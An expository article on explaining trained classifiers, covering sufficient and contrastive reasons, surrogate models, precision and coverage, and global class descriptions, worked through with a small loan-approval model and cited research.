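# Local and global explanations of a trained classifier: why one object received its class, and which attribute combinations describe a class

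## What is there to explain about a trained classifier?

A classifier is a procedure that takes the description of a case and returns one of a fixed set of classes. A bank's classifier takes an applicant's details and returns "approve" or "reject". A chemist's takes the structure of a compound and returns "mutagenic" (likely to cause mutations in DNA) or "not mutagenic". In a trained classifier, a learning algorithm rather than a person produces the rule that leads from description to class, by fitting a model to past cases with known classes. The result may be a decision tree that fits on a page or a neural network with millions of weights. People who use such a model or are affected by its output tend to want to know why a particular case got its class and what leads to that class in general.

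A small classifier for loan applications is enough to make these questions precise. It describes each applicant by four yes-or-no properties: stable employment (E), existing debt (D), a good credit history (H) and home ownership (O). It approves applicants with debt exactly when they have a good credit history, and applicants without debt exactly when they have stable employment. Home ownership has no effect on the result.

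| Stable employment (E) | Existing debt (D) | Good credit history (H) | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | approve |
| yes | yes | no | reject |
| yes | no | yes | approve |
| yes | no | no | approve |
| no | yes | yes | approve |
| no | yes | no | reject |
| no | no | yes | reject |
| no | no | no | reject |

Each row stands for two possible applicants, one who owns a home and one who does not, so there are sixteen possible applicants, and the model approves eight of them. One of the eight is applicant A (third row), who has stable employment, no debt, a good credit history and a home. The model is a little odd as a lending policy, because it approves applicants with a good credit history but no stable employment if they are already in debt, and rejects them if they are not. Trained models can have such quirks, and a good explanation should reveal them.

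### Objects, attributes and conjunctions

In the notation of *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022), a classification problem has a list of attributes (also called features), each with a domain of possible values. The feature space F is the set of all combinations of those values, K is the set of classes, and the classifier is a function κ: F → K. An object is one case given to the classifier, represented as a point in F, so two applicants with the same four answers count as the same object. The classifier assigns a class to every point in F, including combinations that no real applicant has had. The training objects, from which the algorithm learned, usually make up a tiny part of the space.

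A predicate is a yes-or-no statement about an object, such as "has existing debt". The four loan attributes are already predicates, but an attribute with more than two values yields several. In one of Marques-Silva's examples, a toy classifier decides whether an animal is a dolphin from its gills, teeth (few or many), beak and length. The length can be 3, 4 or 5, which gives predicates such as "length is 4". A literal is a predicate or its negation, and a conjunction is several literals joined by "and".

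The dolphin classifier applies its rules in order. It returns "no" for any animal with gills. Of the remaining animals, it returns "yes" for those with many teeth, then "no" for those of length 4, then "yes" for the rest. In other words, it classifies an animal as a dolphin if the animal has no gills and many teeth, or if it has no gills and its length is not 4. Logicians call a rule of this form, conjunctions joined by "or", disjunctive normal form. The beak doesn't affect the class, just as home ownership doesn't in the loan model.

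### The model's class and the true class

Applicant A's true class is the eventual outcome of the loan, repaid or not. The word "approve" in the table is the class the model assigns, and an explanation in the sense used here accounts for that assigned class. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, state that their explanations concern the label the algorithm gives, however often the algorithm errs. One of their examples happens to show this. They trained a classifier to tell handwritten twos from eights, and one of the "twos" in the training data was really a dash, included by mistake. Their method still explained why the model put the dash among the twos, by picking out the strokes one would have to add and remove to move the image towards the eights.

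A rule extracted from a classifier describes the model's predictions, but it is easily mistaken for a fact about the people being classified. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, trained a model on records of people released from prison and extracted short rules from it. One rule states that the model predicts re-arrest for unmarried black men with one to five prior offences whose crime was not against property. Read as a finding about those men, the rule would defame them while appearing to be statistical evidence. Ribeiro and colleagues read it as a finding about the model, and concluded that using the model for bail decisions would be unfair.

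An explanation of the model comes closer to an explanation of the world when the model is accurate. In *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction*, Robnik-Šikonja (2018) holds that an explanation can be correct even if the prediction is wrong, but also reports that more accurate models give better explanations in experiments. These claims are compatible because if a model has captured most of what determines the true class, a faithful account of the model will also be roughly true of the world. This inference rests on the model's accuracy, and the explanation adds no support for it.

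### One object or the whole model

The distinction between the two questions is older than most of the models people now apply it to. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on infectious diseases using rules from medical experts. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a chapter by Scott, Clancey and colleagues that goes back to a 1977 paper, describes the part of the program that answered questions about its advice. The program kept a static store of medical facts and rules, which were the same for every patient, separate from a dynamic store of the information and conclusions from a single consultation.

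A physician could ask MYCIN how it decides that an organism might be *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. MYCIN listed the information that the relevant rules generally use (the site of the culture, the organism's gram stain and its shape), noted that the last two tend to occur together, and gave the numbers of five rules. A physician could also ask how MYCIN knew that organism-1, from the current patient, was *E. coli*. MYCIN then named the three rules that had contributed, showed how the certainty had risen from 0.47 to 0.55 to 0.74, and noted that the physician had earlier suggested *E. coli* with a certainty of 0.3. It distinguished the two kinds of question crudely but effectively, by requiring a question about a consultation to name a particular item, such as "organism-1".

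That test is close to the modern definition. A local explanation accounts for the class given to one object. A global explanation accounts for the classifier's behaviour, or for one class, without referring to any particular object. Terms vary, and Robnik-Šikonja writes of instance explanation and model explanation. In *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020) connect the global kind with how a model works and the local kind with why it gave a certain output.

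MYCIN had an advantage that trained classifiers lack, since its explanations could largely consist of printing rules that people had written. When machine learning replaced such rules with fitted functions, the global question survived better than the local one. Baehrens and colleagues complained in 2009 that the usual tools, such as methods for selecting useful attributes, gave a single verdict for the whole training set, and that decision trees were the only classifiers to explain individual decisions. (They did acknowledge two papers from the year before, by Robnik-Šikonja, Štrumbelj and Kononenko, which explained single predictions by leaving attributes out.)

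They also found a case where the single verdict misleads. They trained a model on 2,000 chemical compounds to predict mutagenicity and, for each of 4,512 others, measured how the predicted probability responded to a small change in each attribute. For almost all compounds containing an epoxide, a reactive ring-shaped group, more epoxide raised the predicted probability of mutagenicity. For steroids containing an epoxide, the effect was close to zero and slightly negative. Chemists already knew that epoxides don't make steroids mutagenic. So "epoxides make compounds mutagenic" describes the model fairly well overall but wrongly explains its output for a steroid.

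A local answer may be a sufficient reason, which is a smallest set of the object's attribute values that fixes its class whatever the other values are. A global answer may be a class description, which is a list of conjunctions meant to cover the class. Both local and global answers may also use importance scores, which measure how much each attribute contributes.

The word "local" can also refer to a neighbourhood of the object, which causes some confusion. Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021), in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, count as local any method that explains the prediction for one object "or group of nearby instances", and many such methods describe the model's behaviour near the object. A local explanation in the sense defined above starts from one object but may also apply to others. If A was approved because of a conjunction that A satisfies, other applicants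 may satisfy it too.

### Reading the model or querying it

Someone who has the model can explain it from its structure, such as the thresholds in a decision tree or the weights of a network. Anyone who can only submit objects and see the resulting classes has to treat the model as a black box. Carrillo and colleagues call the first kind of method model-specific and the second model-agnostic.

The difference hardly matters for the loan classifier, because sixteen test applications reveal the entire function. Thirty yes-or-no attributes already give more than a billion possible objects, so a black-box method must sample. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) presented an early method of this type, TREPAN, which builds a decision tree to imitate a neural network. TREPAN generates artificial objects with attribute values drawn from the distributions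 in the training data, has the network classify them, and considers at least 1,000 objects before it chooses each split in the tree. The finished tree is a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to imitate the classifier and used to explain it.

Querying works on any classifier. Craven and Shavlik pointed out that TREPAN places no requirements on the network's architecture or training, and would work equally well for quite different kinds of classifier. But querying does not guarantee that an explanation is correct. Carrillo and colleagues warn that explanations built from a sample vary with the sample. Marques-Silva considers the lack of any guarantee disqualifying where the stakes are high, and cites an explanation of a bank's decision that was consistent with both a declined application and an approved one. Marques-Silva favours encoding the model's structure as logical constraints and having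 an automated reasoner prove that the explanation holds. This requires full access to the model and an encoding suited to its type.

Another limit of querying is that it can explain only the function κ, not the mechanism that computes it, however many samples we take. A tree and a neural network that both reproduce the loan table give the same answer to every query, so a method that relies only on those answers must explain them identically.

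### Fidelity, precision and coverage

Surrogates and sampled rules can be wrong about the model, so we need to measure how closely they match it. Fidelity is the share of objects on which an explanation or surrogate agrees with the classifier, while accuracy is the share on which a model agrees with the true class. Craven and Shavlik reported both for TREPAN. On heart disease data, its tree agreed with the network on 94.1% of test cases and with the true diagnosis on 81.8%. On a set of DNA sequences, the tree agreed with the network in only 85.7% of cases and with the true class in 87.6%. The tree must therefore have been right in some cases where the network was wrong, but those disagreements still count against it if its purpose is to explain the network.

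Two further measures are useful for a single rule of the form "if these conditions hold, the class is c". Coverage is the share of objects to which the rule applies, and precision is the share of those objects to which the classifier gives class c. Ribeiro and colleagues define both as probabilities over a chosen distribution of objects, and they also measure precision against the model's class rather than the true one.

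If all sixteen possible applicants count equally, the rule "if the applicant has stable employment, the model approves" has a coverage of 8/16, or 50%, because eight of them have stable employment. The model approves six of those eight, so the rule's precision is 75%. The rule becomes a surrogate for the model if it also rejects the eight applicants without stable employment. The model rejects six of them, so the surrogate agrees with the model on 6 + 6 = 12 of the sixteen applicants, a fidelity of 75%.

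Adding a condition gives the rule "if the applicant has stable employment and owns a home", which applies to four applicants, three of whom the model approves. The longer rule covers fewer applicants (25%) but is no more reliable, because home ownership is irrelevant and precision stays at 75%. The corresponding surrogate matches the model on three of these four applicants and on seven of the other twelve, so its fidelity is 10/16, or 62.5%.

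All these figures depend on the population of applicants. Suppose that only one applicant in ten has debt, while the other attributes are evenly split and all four are independent. Among applicants with stable employment, the model approves everyone without debt and half of those with debt, so the precision of the original rule becomes 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95%. The rule would therefore meet the 95% threshold that Ribeiro and colleagues set in their experiments, but it would fail in the evenly mixed population, although the model is the same in both. Only a rule that holds for every possible object keeps its precision, 100%, in any population to which it applies.

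## Why did this object receive its class?

The strictest explanation of one decision is a rule, built from facts about the object, that has no exceptions and no unnecessary conditions. For example, applicant A, who was approved, has stable employment, no debt, a good credit history and a home. The explanation identifies which of these facts are enough to guarantee approval.

### Values that settle the class

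Write v for the object and vᵢ for its value on attribute i. In the definition that Marques-Silva gives, a set S of attributes is sufficient for the class of v if

for every x in F: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then κ(x) = κ(v).

A set of attributes guarantees an object's class if the classifier gives that class to every object with the same values for those attributes, whatever values the other attributes take. A sufficient reason is a set that guarantees the class but no longer does so if any attribute is removed.

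For A, employment and the absence of debt form a sufficient reason, {E, no D}. Four possible applicants share these two values, because credit history and home ownership can still vary, and the model approves all four. Neither value is enough alone, because the model rejects employed applicants who have debt and lack a good credit history, and it also rejects unemployed applicants without debt.

Another sufficient reason is {E, H}, which is less obvious because it leaves out debt, the attribute that determines which test the model applies. An applicant with both employment and a good credit history passes either test, so A would still be approved after taking on debt. There are no other sufficient reasons. {no D, H} fails because the model rejects unemployed applicants without debt, and home ownership never affects the decision.

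A reason is "smallest" in this definition if no attribute can be left out of it, even if another reason has fewer attributes. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, call such a reason subset-minimal, and they call a reason with the fewest attributes cardinally minimal. Every cardinally minimal reason is also subset-minimal.

Two research teams arrived at the idea independently. In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) started from classifiers that compute a probability and compare it with a threshold. Such a classifier gives each object a yes or a no, so it is a logical function of the object's attributes. They compiled that function into a decision diagram, a graph that is followed by checking one attribute at a time. They called their explanations prime-implicant explanations, after the term in logic for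 a conjunction that guarantees a formula is true but would no longer do so if any part were removed.

Shih and colleagues proposed a second kind of explanation, which identifies the positive attributes responsible for a positive decision. In their example, a classifier admits a student who has work experience, has not applied before, passed the entrance exam and has the expected grades. Work experience and grades explain the decision, because the classifier would have admitted the student without the other two. The two kinds of explanation are the same for monotone classifiers, in which changing an attribute from no to yes never moves an object out of the positive class. The loan model is not monotone, since debt helps some applicants and harms others.

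*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) draws on abduction, the search for hypotheses that would account for an observation. Its method works for any model that can be written as constraints for an automated solver, and it needs no decision diagram. The results are called abductive explanations. The term "sufficient reason" came later, according to Darwiche's 2023 tutorial *Logic for Explainable AI*.

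### Changes that alter the class

A rejected applicant usually wants to know what would have had to be different. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, answer with contrastive reasons. A set Y of attributes can alter the class of v if

there is an x in F with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ κ(v).

A set of attributes Y is a contrastive reason for an object's class if changing values within Y can change the class while all other attributes keep the object's values. No smaller subset of Y may be enough to do this.

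A has two contrastive reasons, {E} and {D, H}. {E} is one because the classifier would reject A if A lost the job. {D, H} is the other because the classifier would reject A if A both took on debt and lost the good credit history, but neither change alone would lead to rejection.

The model rejects an applicant who differs from A only in lacking employment, and the contrastive reasons are {E} and {D}. Either finding a stable job or going into debt would bring approval. Going into debt is absurd advice, but it is correct about the model and exposes the quirk in the lending policy from a single application.

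A yes-or-no attribute can change in only one way. When attributes have more values, a contrastive reason guarantees only that some change to the attributes in it will alter the class. Darwiche gives the example of Lara, an overweight patient with diabetes and blood type A, whom a small decision tree classifies as positive for a disease. One contrastive reason consists of her weight and blood type. With two other weight categories and three other blood types, there are six ways to change both, and only three alter the class. The tree would classify Lara as negative if she were underweight with type O, but not if she were underweight with type AB.

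Darwiche's remedy is to let a reason contain sets of values. One such reason is that Lara is overweight or has a blood type other than O. Another is that her weight is not normal or her blood type is A or B. Any change that makes either reason false also alters the class, and together the two reasons cover all three changes that alter it.

If there are more than two classes, "another class" may not be the one the applicant wants. Suppose a bank can grant a large loan, grant a small one or decline. Darwiche suggests that someone who got the small loan but hoped for the large one can treat "small" and "decline" as a single class, then ask what would move them out of it. Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*, build the comparison into the definition. For a question of the form "why P but not Q?", they compute causes for both outcomes and describe the difference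 between them.

### How the two kinds of reason determine each other

The condition "E and (no D or H)" covers everything in A's favour. Darwiche calls such a condition the complete reason. It is the weakest condition that guarantees the class and is built from the object's own values using only "and" and "or".

The condition "E and (no D or H)" expands to "(E and no D) or (E and H)", which gives the two sufficient reasons. The unexpanded condition has two requirements, and A loses the approval if either one fails. The first fails if E changes, and the second fails only if D and H both change. These are the two contrastive reasons.

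Ignatiev and colleagues proved in 2020 that the same relation holds for every classifier and every object. A hitting set shares at least one element with each set in a given family, and it is minimal if removing any element would break this. The sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive reasons, and vice versa. For A, a set that hits both {E} and {D, H} must contain E and at least one of D and H, so the minimal ones are {E, D} and {E, H}. In the other direction, the minimal sets that hit both {E, D} and {E, H} are {E} and {D, H}.

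To prove the theorem, first suppose that S contains no attribute from some contrastive reason Y. Then we can change the class by changing only attributes in Y, which leaves S fixed, so S is not sufficient. Conversely, suppose that S is not sufficient. Then some object agrees with v on S but has another class. The attributes on which the two objects differ must include a contrastive reason, and S contains none of them. So the sufficient sets are exactly the hitting sets, and the minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets.

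The result carries over from Raymond Reiter's work on fault diagnosis in the 1980s. In a faulty machine, a conflict is a minimal set of components that cannot all be working, and a diagnosis is a minimal set whose failure would account for the fault. Marques-Silva treats each attribute as a component, which "works" if it keeps the object's value, and treats a change of class as the fault. Conflicts then become sufficient reasons, and diagnoses become contrastive ones.

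An attribute therefore belongs to some sufficient reason exactly when it belongs to some contrastive reason. The duality can also reveal mistakes, including one in the paper that proves it. That paper's example is a decision tree that predicts whether a user will read or skip a text. The tree predicts "skip" for long texts and for short texts by an unknown author in an old thread, and "read" for all others. For a short text by a known author in a new thread, Ignatiev and colleagues conclude from inspecting the tree that {short, new thread} is the only sufficient reason.

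Both {short, new thread} and {short, known author} are sufficient reasons for the prediction "read". If the text were moved to an old thread, the tree would still predict "read" because the author is known. The thread alone is therefore not a contrastive reason, as it would be if {short, new thread} were the only sufficient reason. {short, known author} is easy to overlook because the tree classifies this text without testing the author.

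### Finding a reason by deletion

The standard algorithm starts with all the object's values, which trivially settle its class, and tries to remove them one at a time. After each removal, a solver checks whether the remaining values still guarantee the class. If they do, the attribute stays out. Otherwise it goes back in. With the attributes in the order E, D, H, O, the run for applicant A looks like this:

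| Attribute released | Values still fixed | Is there a rejected applicant with these values? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | no D, H, O | yes, one without employment | keep E |
| D | E, H, O | no | drop D |
| H | E, O | yes, one with debt and without a good credit history | keep H |
| O | E, H | no | drop O |

The result is {E, H}. If the algorithm tests H before D, it returns {E, no D} instead. It can drop H because employment and the absence of debt are still fixed and together determine the class, but it must then keep D. The algorithm drops whichever of D and H it tests first, and keeps E in any order because both reasons contain it.

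The model rejects an applicant if (D and not H) or (not D and not E). To check {E, H} without going through the applicants one by one, the solver adds "E and H" to this formula and searches for values that make everything true. There are none, because "H" contradicts the first bracket and "E" contradicts the second. This proves that the model rejects no applicant with these values, including applicants no one has ever observed.

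The algorithm needs only one pass, with one solver call per attribute. If a set of values fails to guarantee the class, every subset of it fails too, because the same exceptions still match. An attribute that the algorithm had to keep early on is therefore still needed as the set shrinks.

A version of the same procedure finds contrastive reasons. It starts with all attributes free and goes through them one by one, fixing each one only if the class can still change. It ends with {D, H} if it fixes E first and with {E} if it fixes D first. Marques-Silva traces the algorithm to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant and notes that some authors find it implicit in nineteenth-century work.

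The order of deletion matters more as the number of attributes grows. In 2018, Ignatiev and colleagues trained small neural networks to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits, such as ones and threes, in 784-pixel images. When they removed pixels row by row from the top left corner, the reasons that remained lay in the bottom part of the image. These reasons were correct, they noted, but gave a viewer no reasonable hint of why the image counted as a one or a three. Removing the pixels far from the centre first, or the dark pixels first, produced different reasons for the same two images. Since each of these reasons is a valid proof, choosing among them requires a judgement, outside the logic, about which attributes are worth mentioning.

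One way to choose is to find a reason with the fewest attributes, and the duality provides a method. The algorithm collects sets of changes that lead to another class, and at each step it tries a smallest set containing at least one attribute from every set found so far. For A, it first tries the empty set, and the solver may find a rejected applicant who differs from A only in employment. The algorithm then tries {E}, and the solver finds a rejected applicant with debt and no good credit history, which adds {D, H} to the collection. Next, the algorithm tries {E, no D} or {E, H}. The solver finds no rejected applicant who matches, so the search ends.

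Searching for a reason with the fewest attributes can take far longer than deletion, and it shortened the reasons only modestly in the experiments of Ignatiev and colleagues. On US House of Representatives voting records, where each object has 16 attributes, reasons averaged 4.56 attributes with deletion and 3.46 with the search. On three of the twelve datasets, the search did not finish all the objects within half an hour.

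Ignatiev and colleagues also compared their results with those of Shih and colleagues for one voting record that both teams' classifiers labelled Republican. The reasons for the Bayesian network classifier's decision each contained nine votes, while those for four neural networks contained three to five. Ignatiev and colleagues suggest that neural networks may generalise better. However, the comparison does not show that their method gives more concise explanations, because the two teams explained different classifiers.

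### Rules that hold with high probability

Strict reasons can be long. Across the twelve datasets, those found by deletion contained 60.5% of the attributes on average, and for some objects the algorithm could not drop any. This is partly because, under the definition, one exception anywhere in the feature space disqualifies a shorter reason, even if no such object will ever occur.

A relaxed definition tolerates some exceptions. In the version that Bassan and colleagues give, one chooses a distribution over objects and a threshold δ, and a set S is a δ-sufficient reason for v if

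Pr( κ(z) = κ(v) | z agrees with v on S ) ≥ δ,

where z is an object drawn from the distribution. The left-hand side is the precision of the rule whose conditions are v's values on S. Setting δ to 1 brings back the strict definition, provided that every object has some chance of occurring. If all sixteen loan applicants are equally likely, {E} has a probability of 75%, so with a threshold of 70% employment alone explains A's approval. The explanation is half as long as a strict one, and it is wrong for one employed applicant in four.

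A less obvious drawback is that adding information can now make a reason worse. In the same population, {H} also reaches 75%. Adding the fact that A has no debt lowers this to 50%, because the model does not use credit history for applicants without debt. In Bassan and colleagues' terms, the probability is not monotone, which breaks the deletion algorithm.

Suppose that nine in ten applicants have debt, that employment and credit history are evenly split, that all attributes are independent, and that δ is 90%. In the order E, D, H, O, the algorithm keeps E because the probability without it is only 50%. It then drops D, keeps H because the probability without it is 55%, and drops O. The result is {E, H}, but {H} alone would have been enough, with a probability of 95%. E became unnecessary once D was dropped, but the algorithm does not retest attributes it has kept. Finding a minimal relaxed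 reason is therefore a hard problem even for decision trees.

The example also shows how a relaxed reason can mislead its recipient. "The model approved you because of your good credit history" would rely on a rule that is right for 95% of the applicants it covers, but for only half of those without debt, and A has no debt. Employment secured A's approval, and the explanation leaves it out.

The best-known heuristic for relaxed reasons is Anchors, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues that produced the rules about released prisoners. It starts with an empty rule and adds conditions one at a time, whereas deletion removes them. In each round, it forms candidate rules by adding conditions that are true of the object. For each candidate, it generates objects that satisfy the rule, runs the classifier on them and estimates the rule's precision from the outputs. The most promising candidates go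 on to the next round. The search ends when a rule's estimated precision is above the threshold with high confidence, and Anchors selects the passing rule with the largest coverage.

*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2022) describes Anchors as a bandit procedure, named after the problem of a gambler choosing which of several slot machines to try next. Anchors uses its queries where they most help distinguish the best candidates from the rest, which takes fewer queries than sampling every candidate equally.

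With a threshold of 95%, no single condition passes for A in the evenly mixed population. {E} and {H} come closest at 75%, and extending {E} yields {E, no D} and {E, H}, which are the strict reasons. In the earlier population with little debt, {E} reaches 95%, so a threshold of 90% would let the search stop at {E}. Like other methods that only query the model, Anchors works on any classifier but cannot guarantee that its rule has no exceptions.

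Watson and colleagues define a probability of sufficiency, which they liken to precision, and a probability of necessity, which they liken to recall. The probability of necessity is the share of objects in the class that meet the condition, so it can show how much of the class a precise rule leaves out. In the evenly mixed population, {E} scores 75% on both. {E, no D} scores 100% on sufficiency but only 50% on necessity, because half of the approved applicants don't meet that condition.

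Watson and colleagues also question whether the shortest explanation is the best one. Their imaginary applicant, Anne, learns that either higher savings or a college degree would have secured a loan. Each is a single change, but Anne has just started a new job. She could reach the savings target within a year, while a degree would mean giving up the job. They therefore let the user rank the possible conditions, and consider length only if the user cares about it.

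### What no explainer can deliver

Some requirements for explanations conflict no matter how much computing power is available. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability* (2022), Amgoud and Ben-Naim list ten desirable properties of an explainer and examine which are compatible. The explainers they consider give reasons for a class without referring to a particular object. One axiom, Exhaustivity, requires the reasons to include every attribute value that can affect the class. Another, Coreness, allows only values shared by every object in the class.

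The loan model shows why no explainer can satisfy both Exhaustivity and Coreness. A good credit history makes a difference for applicants with debt, so an explainer must include it to satisfy Exhaustivity. But the model approves some applicants without a good credit history, so including it violates Coreness. The approved applicants have no attribute value in common, so an explainer that satisfies Coreness can give no informative explanation for their class.

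Choosing between these axioms means choosing between sufficient and necessary reasons. Amgoud and Ben-Naim prove that an explainer's reasons guarantee the class and together cover all of it exactly when the explainer satisfies three other axioms: every reason applies to some object in the class, every object in the class satisfies some reason, and reasons for different classes never apply to the same object.

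Relaxed rules fail the last requirement, Coherence. In the evenly mixed population, "employed, so approve" and "no good credit history, so reject" each have a precision of 75%, and an employed applicant without a good credit history satisfies both. Amgoud and Ben-Naim show that explainers that work from a finite dataset can violate Coherence. They regard these explainers as an abstraction of Anchors and of LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs around one object.

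Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, similarly analyzed explanations of how a decision could have been different. They found seven combinations of axioms that no explainer can satisfy. One combination requires that an explanation always exist, that it consist of values the object has, and that every way of replacing those values change the class. Their counterexample is a classifier that suggests outings. On a freezing day, it suggests the cinema for a friend who likes reading. The suggestion would change if the day were hot, but not if it were mild. It would also change if the friend liked skiing instead of reading, but not if the friend liked climbing. Changing both values does not guarantee a different outing either.

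An explainer can instead give new values that would lead to another class. Losing the job would change A's class, but this depends on A's other values, since the model approves unemployed applicants who have debt and a good credit history. Having debt and no good credit history leads to rejection whatever the other values are. Amgoud and Cooper call an explanation credulous if it depends on the object's other values and sceptical if it holds regardless of them. They find that nearly all existing counterfactual methods produce credulous explanations. A sceptical explanation that uses only values the object lacks does not always exist.

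They call contrastive reasons for attributes with many values "of no use to a human user", because such a reason establishes that some change would work without specifying which. This is fair if the user sees only the names of the attributes. But to establish a contrastive reason, the solver has to find an object with another class, and that object's values show a change that works. For example, Lara can learn that her result would have been negative if she were underweight and had blood type O, although neither is a change a patient could aim for.

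## Which combinations of attributes describe a class?

A sufficient reason for A's approval lists values that A has, but an auditor who wants to know how the bank's model treats applicants in general has no particular applicant to start from. The auditor may want a condition that guarantees approval, a condition that every approved applicant meets, or a list of conjunctions that together account for all approvals. The loan model is small enough to work out all three, and the answers differ.

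### Conditions that guarantee the class

A condition φ is class-sufficient for a class c if

for every x in F: if x satisfies φ, then κ(x) = c.

Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro (2026), in *Explaining Classification Through Global Sufficient Reasons and its Complexity*, call a condition a global sufficient reason for a class if every object that satisfies it belongs to the class. The class may have many other members. A contradictory condition such as "in debt and not in debt" qualifies trivially, because no object satisfies it. Calautti and colleagues therefore look for maximal global sufficient reasons. One is maximal by inclusion if no other covers all the same objects plus others, and maximal by count if no other covers more objects.

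To see the difference, suppose another bank approves anyone who has stable employment or has both debt and a good credit history. "E" covers eight of the sixteen possible applicants and "D and H" covers four. Both are maximal by inclusion, since some applicants with debt and a good history lack stable employment, but only "E" is maximal by count.

For the original loan model, the maximal plain conjunctions are "E and no D", "D and H" and "E and H". Each covers four of the eight approved applicants, and dropping a literal from any of them would make it cover an applicant the model rejects. They are the prime implicants of approval. A satisfies "E and no D" and "E and H", which are A's two sufficient reasons. "D and H" is not a reason for A, who has no debt.

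Calautti and colleagues also allow comparisons between attributes, so each part of a conjunction may state that an attribute equals or differs from either a fixed value or another attribute. Their example, also about a loan, approves anyone with stable employment whose debt status equals their credit history, written "E and D = H". They explain that this makes debt acceptable with a good history, and a poor history acceptable without debt.

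This condition is class-sufficient for the loan model here too, but it leaves out A, who has a job, no debt and a good history. A reader who mistook it for the whole policy might conclude that a good history harms applicants without debt. The richer language adds two more maximal conditions, "H and E ≠ D" and "E ≠ D and D = H". The second covers people with a job but neither debt nor a good history, and people with debt and a good history but no job. It does guarantee the class, but few people would recognise it as a reason.

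### Conditions that every member meets

Reversing the implication gives a class-necessary condition:

for every x in F: if κ(x) = c, then x satisfies φ.

Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro (2025), in *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification*, recommend necessary conditions for several purposes. A loan applicant can learn what approval requires. Someone who wants to avoid a class can violate any condition necessary for it. An auditor can detect bias, for example by finding that being male is necessary for a loan.

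The empty condition is trivially necessary for any class, because every object meets it. The informative necessary conditions are the minimal ones, which cover as few objects outside the class as possible. "Minimal" can again refer to inclusion or to count, but Calautti and colleagues prove that the two always agree. A conjunction holds for every object in a class exactly when each of its parts does, so joining all such parts gives the strongest necessary condition. Any other way of writing this condition covers the same objects. In contrast, a conjunction can be sufficient even when none of its parts is. For example, neither "E" nor "no D" alone guarantees approval, but together they do. A class can therefore have several maximal sufficient conditions that cover different objects.

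No single literal is necessary for approval in the loan model, because the approved applicants have no attribute value in common. No equality or inequality between two attributes is necessary either, because each one fails for some approved applicant. The minimal necessary condition in Calautti and colleagues' language is therefore empty.

Yet every approved applicant has a job or a good credit history, so "E or H" is necessary for approval. Calautti and colleagues deliberately exclude "or" from their language, apart from the limited choice that an equality expresses. With unrestricted use of "or", one could describe any class exactly by listing its members, but the description would be too long to read. Because of this restriction, the language cannot express any informative requirement for approval in the loan model.

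Such requirements can still be found by looking at the other class. The prime implicants of rejection are "D and no H", "no E and no D" and "no E and no H". An approved applicant must avoid all three, which gives the requirements "H or no D", "E or D" and "E or H". Calautti and colleagues trace this construction to 2019 work by Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, who called a minimal combination that rules out a class a "counterexample" to that class. The most revealing requirement is "E or D", because it means that an applicant without a job must be in debt to get a loan.

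### Complete, shortest and most informative descriptions

A class description joins class-sufficient conjunctions with "or" until they cover the class. The complete description of approval uses all the prime implicants:

(E and no D) or (D and H) or (E and H).

The last conjunction is true but unnecessary, because anyone with a job and a good history either has no debt, and so meets "E and no D", or has debt, and so meets "D and H". The other two are both necessary in a list of plain conjunctions, because only "E and no D" covers employed applicants with neither debt nor a good history, and only "D and H" covers applicants without a job. The shortest description is therefore "(E and no D) or (D and H)".

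Both descriptions pick out the same eight applicants, but only the complete list includes "E and H", which shows that A would still get the loan after taking on debt. The shorter list implies this too, but A would have to combine its two conjunctions to find out. An auditor checking what the model does would probably prefer the shorter list, and an applicant planning ahead would probably prefer the complete one.

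Ranking conjunctions by how many people they cover can give a third result. In the population from the first section where only one applicant in ten has debt, the model approves half of all applicants. "E and no D" covers 45% of the population, "E and H" covers 25% and "D and H" only 5%. A report that listed the two rules with the highest coverage would choose "E and no D" and "E and H", which together account for 95% of approvals. The only approved applicants it would omit are those with debt and a good history but no job, whose approvals reveal the model's quirk.

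Which conjunctions are dispensable also depends on the language. If it allows equalities, "E and H" can be part of an exact two-part description, with "E ≠ D and D = H" covering the remaining approvals. The choice of language can greatly affect the length of a description. For example, a rule that accepts an object with at least three of five properties, written as a list of conjunctions, needs one conjunction for each choice of three properties, or ten conjunctions with 30 literals in total. *Explainable AI using expressive Boolean formulas* (2023) gives a version with "and" and "or" exchanged that still has 29 literals, and proposes adding "at least three of" to the language as an operator.

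A short description of one class may also leave the other class hard to explain. Suppose a model approves anyone who submits both documents from any one of ten pairs. Two submitted documents explain an approval, but explaining a rejection takes ten missing documents, one from each pair. Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025), in *Interpretable DNFs*, therefore count a description as interpretable only if both the class and its complement can be written with short conjunctions. The loan model meets this requirement, because "(D and no H) or (no D and no E)" describes rejection with two literals per conjunction.

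### The shortest formula

One can also look for the shortest formula of any shape, without requiring a list of conjunctions. Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability via Short Formulas*, define two versions of this problem. The general problem is to find the shortest formula equivalent to a given one. The special problem is to find the shortest formula that is true of a given object and guarantees its class. The length of a formula is the number of attributes, connectives and negations in it, counting repetitions.

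The shortest list for approval has length 8, with four attributes, three connectives and one negation. No equivalent formula is shorter. Debt helps some applicants and harms others, so D must appear both with and without a negation, and E and H must each appear too. But another formula has the same length:

(no D or H) and (E or D).

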